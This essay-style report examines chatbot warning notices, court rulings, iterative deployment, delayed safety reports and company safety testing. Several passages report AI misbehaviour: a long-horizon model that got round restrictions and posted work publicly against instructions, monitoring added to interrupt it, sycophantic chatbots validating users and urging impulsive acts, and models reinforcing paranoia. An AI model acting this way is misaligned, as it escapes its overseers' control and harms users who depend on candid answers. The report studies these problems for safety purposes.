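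The most direct test used the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students read three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time, compared with 15.3 per cent for those who did not.

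The title overstates the finding a little. The results can't rule out that the warning roughly halved the odds of switching, or that it more than doubled them. These students also gave the advice about half the weight that people in earlier research gave to advice, so the warning had little trust to reduce. A worried patient without medical training may react differently.

A reminder to verify the chatbot's advice helped in one experiment. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from a chatbot and answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with the reminder. The researchers compared how often people followed the chatbot when doing so would improve their answer with how often they followed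 it when it would not. The reminder improved this ratio on the logic questions but not on the estimates. Two more elaborate interventions did not improve it on the logic questions.

That is a success for a plain reminder that takes little effort to add, but the people who saw it did not give significantly more correct answers than those who didn't. The researchers had also deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong, so the reminder was justified half the time. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would be justified one time in fifty. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore repeated false alarms.

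More detailed warnings lower people's trust in a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues showed about three-quarters of their 500 participants cards about the risks of using chatbots for health, each with an example of a poor answer and an explanation of its faults. The others saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among those who read the cards and 3.13 among the others, a moderate difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than those about general risks.

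The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. They weakened people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions, but not when people wanted company. All participants had at least the short notice, so the experiment cannot show whether the notice itself has any effect. It also measured only attitudes. Lower trust helps if people become warier of wrong answers in particular, but participants were not asked to tell wrong answers from right ones.

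*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the influence of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interest. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some people saw no label, and some saw only a statement that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and some of these banners included a line about the harm this can do.

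The explicit banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who had read them were about as sure as everyone else that they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to apologise or make amends. The study was large enough to rule out anything but a small effect on either. Flattery may be harder to discount than a false fact, so the result may not apply to factual errors such as a wrong dose.

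A warning can reassure people. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 participants, one of whom said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so more credible. The study is too small to show how common that reaction is, and it found no significant effect from moving the warning or putting it in bold.

These experiments give little reason to think that a standing notice would help users catch anything like 99 per cent of harmful errors. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in telling users where a system tends to fail and in linking answers to their sources, which makes checking easier. A company can post a standing notice without measuring its system's failures by subject, but it would need those measurements to tell users where the system tends to fail.

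### Notices in court

Two cases, one American and one Canadian, suggest that a warning can matter legally even if it has little effect on what users do. In Walters v. OpenAI, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the judge at first let the case proceed without explaining why. On 19 May 2025, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

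The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient alone. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, because Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling offers only limited guidance. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

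The judge's reasoning on fault matters more than the disclaimers for how much error is tolerated. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She looked instead for evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Walters offered none and did not try to rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to prevent such errors "industry-leading", so the judge did not have to decide what error rate would have been too high.

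*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer.

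The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees.

Blanchard and colleagues cite this case as a sign that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. The decision supports that view only indirectly, because it mentions no notice that the chatbot might be wrong, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The two cases also differ in most other respects. Riehl doubted the answer, suffered no loss and was not the person suing, while Moffatt believed the answer, reasonably in the tribunal's view, and paid for flights because of it. Neither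 decision settles the case of someone who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice, relying on the answer as Moffatt did despite having seen a warning as Riehl had.

Neither ruling binds other courts, but Walters shows how an early norm could reinforce itself. Goldman points out that if courts judge care by the industry's standard, OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the standard courts will apply to it. Companies would then have a reason to keep the notice whether or not it helps users, partly because the first companies chose to launch with one.

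The legal protection that disclaimers give companies may not last. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, doubts that courts will keep assuming a reasonable user disbelieves a chatbot once people come to trust these systems and use them at work. If companies remove disclaimers from health answers to win that trust, they weaken their own argument that no reasonable user would have taken the answers as fact.

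## Releasing first and correcting later

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is easier to defend if the company is also finding and fixing them. OpenAI does this through iterative deployment, releasing systems early and in steps so that real use reveals problems to correct.

The cycle begins with staff testing how the model behaves and trying to provoke it into doing harm. A small group of outsiders then tries it. The company then opens it to the public, often under a label such as "preview" or "experimental", and monitors how people use it. When something goes wrong, the company retrains the model, adds a filter or changes its rules, and it can add the failure to its tests for the next model. OpenAI described much the same routine in March 2022, listing early risk analysis, small private trials, limits on use and reviews of past incidents.

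OpenAI also admitted then that a research habit had carried over into a product. Its staff had at first seen GPT-3 as a model for internal research, so they filtered toxic material out of its training data less aggressively than they might have. The company said it put more work into filtering for later models, so the looser norm apparently carried over for only one generation.

### Nine months for GPT-2

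OpenAI had released an earlier model, GPT-2, far more slowly. In February 2019, it announced the model, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first.

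In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the gaps between GPT-2 releases gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and to use what it learned from smaller versions when deciding whether to release larger ones. Four outside research groups studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. One of them, at Cornell University, tested how easily machine-written disinformation fooled people. OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they were doing it.

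In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. This was partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they reported something unflattering.

OpenAI had good reason to be slower with GPT-2 than with a chatbot, because anyone could download the published versions and OpenAI could not take them back. ChatGPT, like GPT-3, stays on OpenAI's own computers, where the company can change it overnight. But Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research into social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A company also cannot take back advice that a model gave before it was withdrawn.

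### The argument for learning in public

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. The company wanted to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It planned to release weaker systems along the way and learn from each, instead of having "one shot to get it right". It said people could then work out what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI promised to grow more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and to change its plans significantly if the harms of releasing them began to outweigh the benefits.

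This argument needs four premises:

- Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
- Mistakes cost little at the start.
- The company notices failures and can trace them to its product.
- The company tightens its practice as the stakes rise.

By March 2025 OpenAI was making the case more forcefully, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also attributed the slow release of GPT-2 to an older belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which had called for "outsized caution" with weak systems.

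Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan GPT-2's release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly to the new account. He said that the release was already iterative and did not depend on expecting a sudden jump, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The 2019 report, which he co-wrote, supports him on the first point, since OpenAI was using smaller versions to learn about larger ones. He was more worried about the burden of proof. In his reading, the new account meant treating concerns as alarmist and continuing to "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

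### What tests miss

Real use reveals failures that tests miss. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the problem about 90 per cent of the time, whereas a million real conversations will contain about 100 examples. Tests may also measure the wrong things. In 2022 OpenAI complained that academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it was seeing, for instance because they measured only one kind of bias or used multiple-choice questions for a product that writes free-form text.

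The best evidence for the premise comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model got round restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that tracks whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor and then restored limited access.

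Here the cycle of release and correction worked much as its defenders say it should, but with a small, closely watched group of employees. The case supports holding a limited trial before release, but it doesn't show that a company needs the public to find such failures. Even this trial had effects outside the company. The model posted some of its work on a public website against instructions, and other people had used that work before OpenAI took the post down.

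### How many failures before anyone acts

Defenders can reply that a small trial is too slow to find rare failures. Suppose a company recognises a pattern after *k* reports, and *d* is the share of failures that somebody reports. On average:

failures before the company acts = *k* / *d*

A strong argument for a wide release is that it reveals rare failures much sooner than a small trial would. If a company needs 50 reports before it acts and people report one failure in 20, it will act after about 1,000 failures. If one conversation in 10,000 fails, a product with 10 million conversations a day reaches that number in a day, while a trial with 10,000 conversations a day would take nearly three years.

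But the number of users does not appear in the formula. With more users, the company finds the problem sooner, but the same number of people are affected first. Closer monitoring does reduce that number. If staff in the small trial reviewed every conversation and recognised every failure, they would need only 50 failures to find the problem, which would take 50 days. While the company worked on a correction, the trial would produce one more failure a day, compared with 1,000 in the wide release.

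The result then depends entirely on *d*, which varies greatly with the kind of failure. Misuse often leaves evidence in the text, but a patient who takes a wrong dose may never connect the illness with the chatbot. If people report one such failure in 10,000, half a million of them will happen before the company has its 50 reports.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its internal attempts to measure social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". Solaiman warns that effects may be difficult to trace to a particular system after release. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that their monitoring of public forums for misuse of GPT-2 did not rule out misuse by states or other skilled groups, which are harder to observe.

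### Whether stakes start low and caution grows

GPT-2 is also the best evidence for the premise that early mistakes do little harm, since the harms OpenAI feared did not visibly follow. However, the stakes depend on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues listed a system for answering medical questions among the early applications. Its developer stressed that it was a proof of concept and that patients should not rely on it.

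OpenAI argued in 2023 for more caution as systems get closer to AGI. An early chatbot is safer than a later one by that measure, but it may be more dangerous for a parent asking about a child's medicine because it is wrong more often.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always differ so little from the old ones. The same difficulty can arise without any change to the model, because the stakes jump if people start using a chatbot for emotional support.

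There is evidence that companies become more cautious when they see a serious risk. OpenAI's 2026 pause is one example. In 2025 Google delayed wider access to Deep Think, a mode for harder reasoning, to take "extra time" for safety tests and expert advice, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5*. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model that can write working attack code, to approved customers, according to FORSMILE's Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース10選* (2026).

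These decisions mostly concern dangers such as cyberattacks or systems escaping control, so they are weaker evidence that a company becomes stricter when the danger is a wrong dose or an unhealthy attachment. Even for the largest risks, companies have not always become stricter. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that OpenAI had revised its framework for severe risks in April 2025. The company would now consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It also dropped persuasion, meaning a model's ability to manipulate people, from the categories it assesses before release.

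### Labels that postpone obligations

When a company promises to publish a safety report on release, the deadline depends on what counts as a release. If a public trial labelled "experimental" doesn't count, people may use the model for weeks before the company has to publish the report.

Google relied on this distinction in 2025. On 25 March it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Kavukcuoglu (2025) wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, which summarises how a developer built and tested a model. It had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish safety reports on major public releases that advanced the state of the art, and it made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House pledge almost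 certainly covered the new model.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the model card was missing because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the production launch, after gathering feedback from a limited release. But TIME notes that Google had made the model available days earlier to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

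Google published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model, which it was by then calling a preview. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) put off the detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series became generally available. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which found that the model's abilities had improved significantly in areas including hacking, but not yet to a dangerous level.

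A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate". In August the company said that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This defence is partly reasonable, because a company can finish its own tests without publishing them, and a card for an experimental version may soon be out of date. But Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the launch, so that outside check, at least, came too late to influence the decision to release.

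Outsiders could not tell how much internal testing Google had finished. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests, but acknowledged that it might be holding back the results until full release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter in August asking Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. Under that definition, an "experimental" release open to the public would count as deployment. An "experimental" label makes people safer only if it limits who uses the model or what they use it for.

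Other companies fell short for different reasons. OpenAI took 22 days to publish its report on Deep Research, a research tool, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a report on it by late August. Since xAI had no part in the 2022 launches, present incentives could explain its conduct at least as well as an inherited habit.

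By late 2026 the leading companies were announcing prominent models without labels such as "preview" or "experimental". OpenAI listed five product releases between 22 September and 4 November, and none of the titles included either word. Google introduced its new model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November.

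Companies were still using the labels. In the same week, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース12選* (2026), OpenAI launched a ChatGPT service for businesses as a beta, and Anthropic added an experimental mode to its programming tool, Claude Code. Companies seem to be using the labels for new features that may really be unfinished, not just out of habit. Google's reporting had also become more detailed. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent outside testing and on monitoring after launch.

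### Whether testing time has shrunk

Faster releases do not necessarily mean shorter tests, because the dates in company records mostly mark announcements and launches. OpenAI's nine months with GPT-2 included time spent watching for misuse of the smaller versions, and Google may have finished much of its testing of Gemini 4 Carbon before it announced the model. Google said it was taking extra time to extend its tests of Deep Think, but it did not say how long the tests took. The British lawmakers asked Google for exact testing timelines for every future release, which would allow a proper comparison.

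Press reports show the pace of releases more clearly. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported that Gemini 3.8 Flash appeared three weeks after its predecessor. Flash models are the smaller, cheaper ones, and Google repeatedly delayed its larger flagship over the same period. A three-week gap leaves little time for tests that start only after the previous launch, but a company can test several models at once, and a small update may need less testing. Trager also thinks iterative deployment works best when changes are small and frequent. These records and reports therefore establish that Google sped up some releases, but they don't establish that it or the industry cut testing time.

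### Lessons from past disasters

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that AI laboratories are prone to drift towards failure even when everyone means well and follows the rules. They identified four mechanisms in the *Challenger* disaster, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, then looked for each one in AI companies.

| Mechanism | Example from a past disaster | Counterpart in AI laboratories |
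|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch | Staff who want a delay must overcome those who want speed |
| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next easier to approve | A release without incident seems to confirm that the tests were adequate |
| Structural secrecy | At Three Mile Island, warnings never reached people able to act on them | Safety findings may not reach those who decide on a release |
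| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The greatest danger for a company that learns by releasing is that it can easily mistake a lack of reported failures for evidence that its product is safe. If people report only one failure in 10,000, thousands of harmful failures could occur over several months without the company hearing of any.

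The obvious objection is that all three cases ended in disaster, so they don't show how often organisations under similar pressure avoid one. Suppose that 90 of 100 organisations doing dangerous work are under heavy production pressure, and that three of the 100 have a disaster. Even if pressure made no difference, there would be a 73 per cent chance that all three were among the 90. In that case, an investigator who studied only those three would find pressure every time and might blame it. Even if pressure did cause all three disasters, 87 of the 90 organisations under pressure would have had none.

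Barkett and colleagues accept much of this. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works, "not how often" it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review suggests that the mechanisms are widespread, but it covered studies that had set out to apply the idea of normalization, so it cannot show how often drift ends in failure either. Barkett and colleagues concede that the signs of drift they see in AI laboratories, such as revised policies and departing safety staff, are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions.

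Normalization is also a poor fit for many chatbot practices because they never had a standard to drift from. Google did set a standard for safety reports in its pledges, so the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card is a better candidate than most. But Google denied that it had departed from its pledges, and its fuller report on Gemini 4 Argon does not look like continued drift.

The cases are still useful for deciding what to guard against. Barkett and colleagues recommend that a company move to each wider stage of release only when it has positive evidence of safety, and that the people who can stop a release be independent of those under pressure to ship. How much delay this justifies depends partly on how often drift leads to serious harm, and three disasters are too few to show this. They also propose an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting AI safety problems, similar to aviation's, which would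 help by collecting cases in which practice drifted without causing serious harm.

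## What companies test for and reward

A company that wants positive evidence of safety before each release has to get it from tests, which find only the kinds of failure their designers thought to measure. Early chatbot developers mostly measured offensive language. As concern about misuse grew, companies also checked whether a model would refuse to help someone who meant harm. A chatbot could pass both kinds of test and still politely agree with a user's worst ideas for weeks.

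### Testing for offence

Some of the people who built the early tests knew that offence was only part of the problem. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a chatbot can do harm. It can produce offensive content (as Tay did), agree with something harmful a user says, or give unsafe advice in a dangerous situation. The paper's example of unsafe advice comes from an earlier study, in which a participant taking the painkiller OxyContin asked Apple's Siri how many drinks were allowed that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then, a mistake that could have been fatal.

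To measure offensive language, Dinan and colleagues gave five systems 180 messages in each of four settings, ranging from friendly small talk to deliberate provocation. They checked the replies with a list of offensive words and two programs trained to recognise unsafe or toxic text. For a forerunner of BlenderBot 3, 2.8 per cent of replies to small talk and 28.3 per cent of replies to openly unsafe messages were flagged by at least one of these three tools. On a separate set of 500 messages, the word list caught only 7 per cent of the unsafe ones, and the best tool caught 49 per cent.

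Offence was still the easiest harm to test for automatically, because a program can look for it in the words of a single reply. Two other harms, agreeing with hateful remarks and giving dangerous advice, depend on context. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but harmful after a hateful remark, and a tester can't recognise a dangerous answer about alcohol without knowing what medication the user is taking. Dinan and colleagues thought developers might fix offensive output by changing the training data or the model, but that the other two harms required a system to recognise when a situation was dangerous. They offered their tests as early checks, which developers could easily game and which could never prove a chatbot free of errors. They also noted that developers usually judged such chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, without measuring the chatbots' effects on people.

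Two years later, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023), in *Appropriateness is all you need!*, criticised what they called "safety-normativity", the assumption that a chatbot is fit to release once its output is safe. Their main example was Google's LaMDA chatbot. Paid workers rated its replies for qualities such as making sense and being interesting, while a separate safety measure went well beyond bad language to cover risks of harm, unfairness to disadvantaged groups, harmful misinformation and opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. But Kempt and colleagues argued that once developers have declared a system safe, they tend to blame any remaining problem on user misuse. They proposed limiting chatbots to talking about what is appropriate in the circumstances, a broader version of the topic limits that OpenAI had once imposed on its customers.

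The emphasis on misuse lasted into 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could block a ChatGPT launch that spring mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to high-stakes questions, including those about suicide and health. It measured false statements and deception too, but mainly to track progress.

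### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A long conversation can harm a user even when each message would look acceptable to a reviewer. Suppose a user suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him, and the chatbot replies that his worry is understandable. He returns more certain, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a conversation that now includes both his suspicion and its sympathetic response. After fifty such exchanges, he may be convinced of the plot.

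In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues looked for this feedback loop in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, for ten turns. Paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. No people took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt various manners, some of which reinforced paranoia. The experiment shows that the loop can happen between two models, but not how often people are drawn into one.

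Their criticism of existing tests does not depend on the simulation. Companies often test with short, fixed conversations, but real ones can run for days. Filters that look for openly suicidal messages may also miss a belief that hardens gradually. OpenAI conceded part of this in 2025, when it listed long conversations among the situations where its safeguards could fall short.

### Training on approval

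Companies also shape a chatbot's behaviour through what they reward in training. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, people or programs score them, and developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

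A simplified score shows how this can teach flattery. Let *Q* be the quality of an answer and *A* the approval it gets from the user, each between 0 and 1, and let *w* be the weight that the developer puts on quality:

*R* = *wQ* + (1 − *w*)*A*

In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether to leave a job tomorrow to sell homemade candles. A candid reply that points out the user's lack of savings scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering reply that praises the user's courage scores 0.5 and 0.9.

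| Weight on quality (*w*) | Score of the candid reply | Score of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The two scores are equal when 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.5*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 5/9, or about 0.56. Training favours candour when *w* is above that value and flattery when it is below, so lowering *w* from 0.6 to 0.5 reverses what the model learns from the same replies.

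Several small changes can cross this line together even if none would alone. If *w* starts at 0.64 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.04, the candid reply still wins after any one change, at 0.60, but the flattering reply wins after all three, at 0.52. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem.

Approval is still worth measuring. A user who asks for a recipe without nuts and gets one with almonds is right to complain, and OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually meant something had gone wrong. Approval is a poor measure when people like an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to confirm their beliefs. They call this a proxy failure, meaning that a system gets better at an easily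 measured stand-in for a goal and worse at the goal itself. Paid raters can share the same preference, so replacing users with them would not necessarily solve the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, describes a similar process in a real product. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The failed update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

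Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse. It also saw memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that this was general. OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

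The update then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. It generally got good results in automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The small share of users who received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people, seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process. It was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, but had not yet made that work part of the process.

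The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this failure. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product, so it mostly measured approval. Approval is *A* in the illustrative score, and OpenAI had increased its weight in the new training. A more flattering model would therefore be expected to do well on the test.

The numbers were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched the new model because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about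 24 hours.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that "this wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The scale of that use may have been new, but OpenAI had warned years before, in its guidelines for GPT-3 customers, that people might grow attached to an open-ended chatbot or bring it medical questions.

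On Liebowitz and Margolis's scale, this looks more like an avoidable mistake than the launch of ChatGPT did. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Waiting would also have done little harm, since users already had a working version. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint that probably sounds more ominous in hindsight, and a company that held back every update over complaints like that would release very few. But OpenAI could have spent a few days finding out what the testers had noticed.

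### Making behaviour block a launch

On 2 May 2025, a week after the rollout finished, OpenAI promised to block a release if tests showed serious enough problems with hallucination (stating false things as fact), deception, reliability or personality. It said it would act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good, and would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also planned an optional early trial to get direct feedback from users.

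OpenAI had long tested its models for suicide and self-harm, but the wider set of tests took longer. When it made GPT-5 the default model in August, it reported improvements over GPT-4o in sycophancy, emotional reliance and responses to mental health emergencies, so it was by then measuring all three in some form. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard safety tests for future models.

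OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, compared the 15 August version with an update released on 3 October. Its emotional reliance test covered unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT, and its mental health test covered users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them on it later.

| Test | August version, acceptable replies | October version, acceptable replies |
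|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August version did far worse on the new tests than on the established self-harm tests, as one would expect if companies mostly fix what they measure. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI deliberately built all these tests from difficult cases and the new ones may have been harder.

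The gains probably also overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly. If two models each failed in 5 per cent of conversations, but in different ones, a test made up entirely of the older model's failures would give the older model zero and the newer one 100 per cent, although neither is better overall. Other measurements showed smaller gains. In real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies fell by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance and by 65 per cent for other mental health conversations. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42 and 39 per cent fewer undesired answers, respectively. Those clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

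OpenAI also estimated how many people such failures could affect. In a given week, about 0.15 per cent of active users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the 700 million weekly users that Dohnány and colleagues cite, those shares would be about a million and half a million people. The company warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change a lot. Still, a small A/B test judged on average ratings could easily hide harm to so few users, because the other 99.85 per cent would dominate the average.

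The October update also shows that the word "blocking" means little without a threshold. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the new version's hallucination rate was 52 per cent, against 49 per cent for the old one. OpenAI had said in May that hallucination could be a reason to stop a launch, and it released the update anyway. That may well have been the right decision, because the rise was small and the gains for people in distress were large. But OpenAI had not published a rate that would have stopped the release, so outsiders could not tell whether its promise had made any difference.

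### What the tests cover in 2026

By late 2025, OpenAI was routinely reporting safety test results when it launched models. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* noted in December that the new model scored higher on the company's tests for self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

The company was also testing long conversations by then. In October 2025 OpenAI had estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes tests using simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model has just written, so an early mistake can lead to a worse one. OpenAI checked every reply, not just the last, and found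 that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. It separately tested whether the model kept to stricter limits for users under 18, including on emotional reliance.

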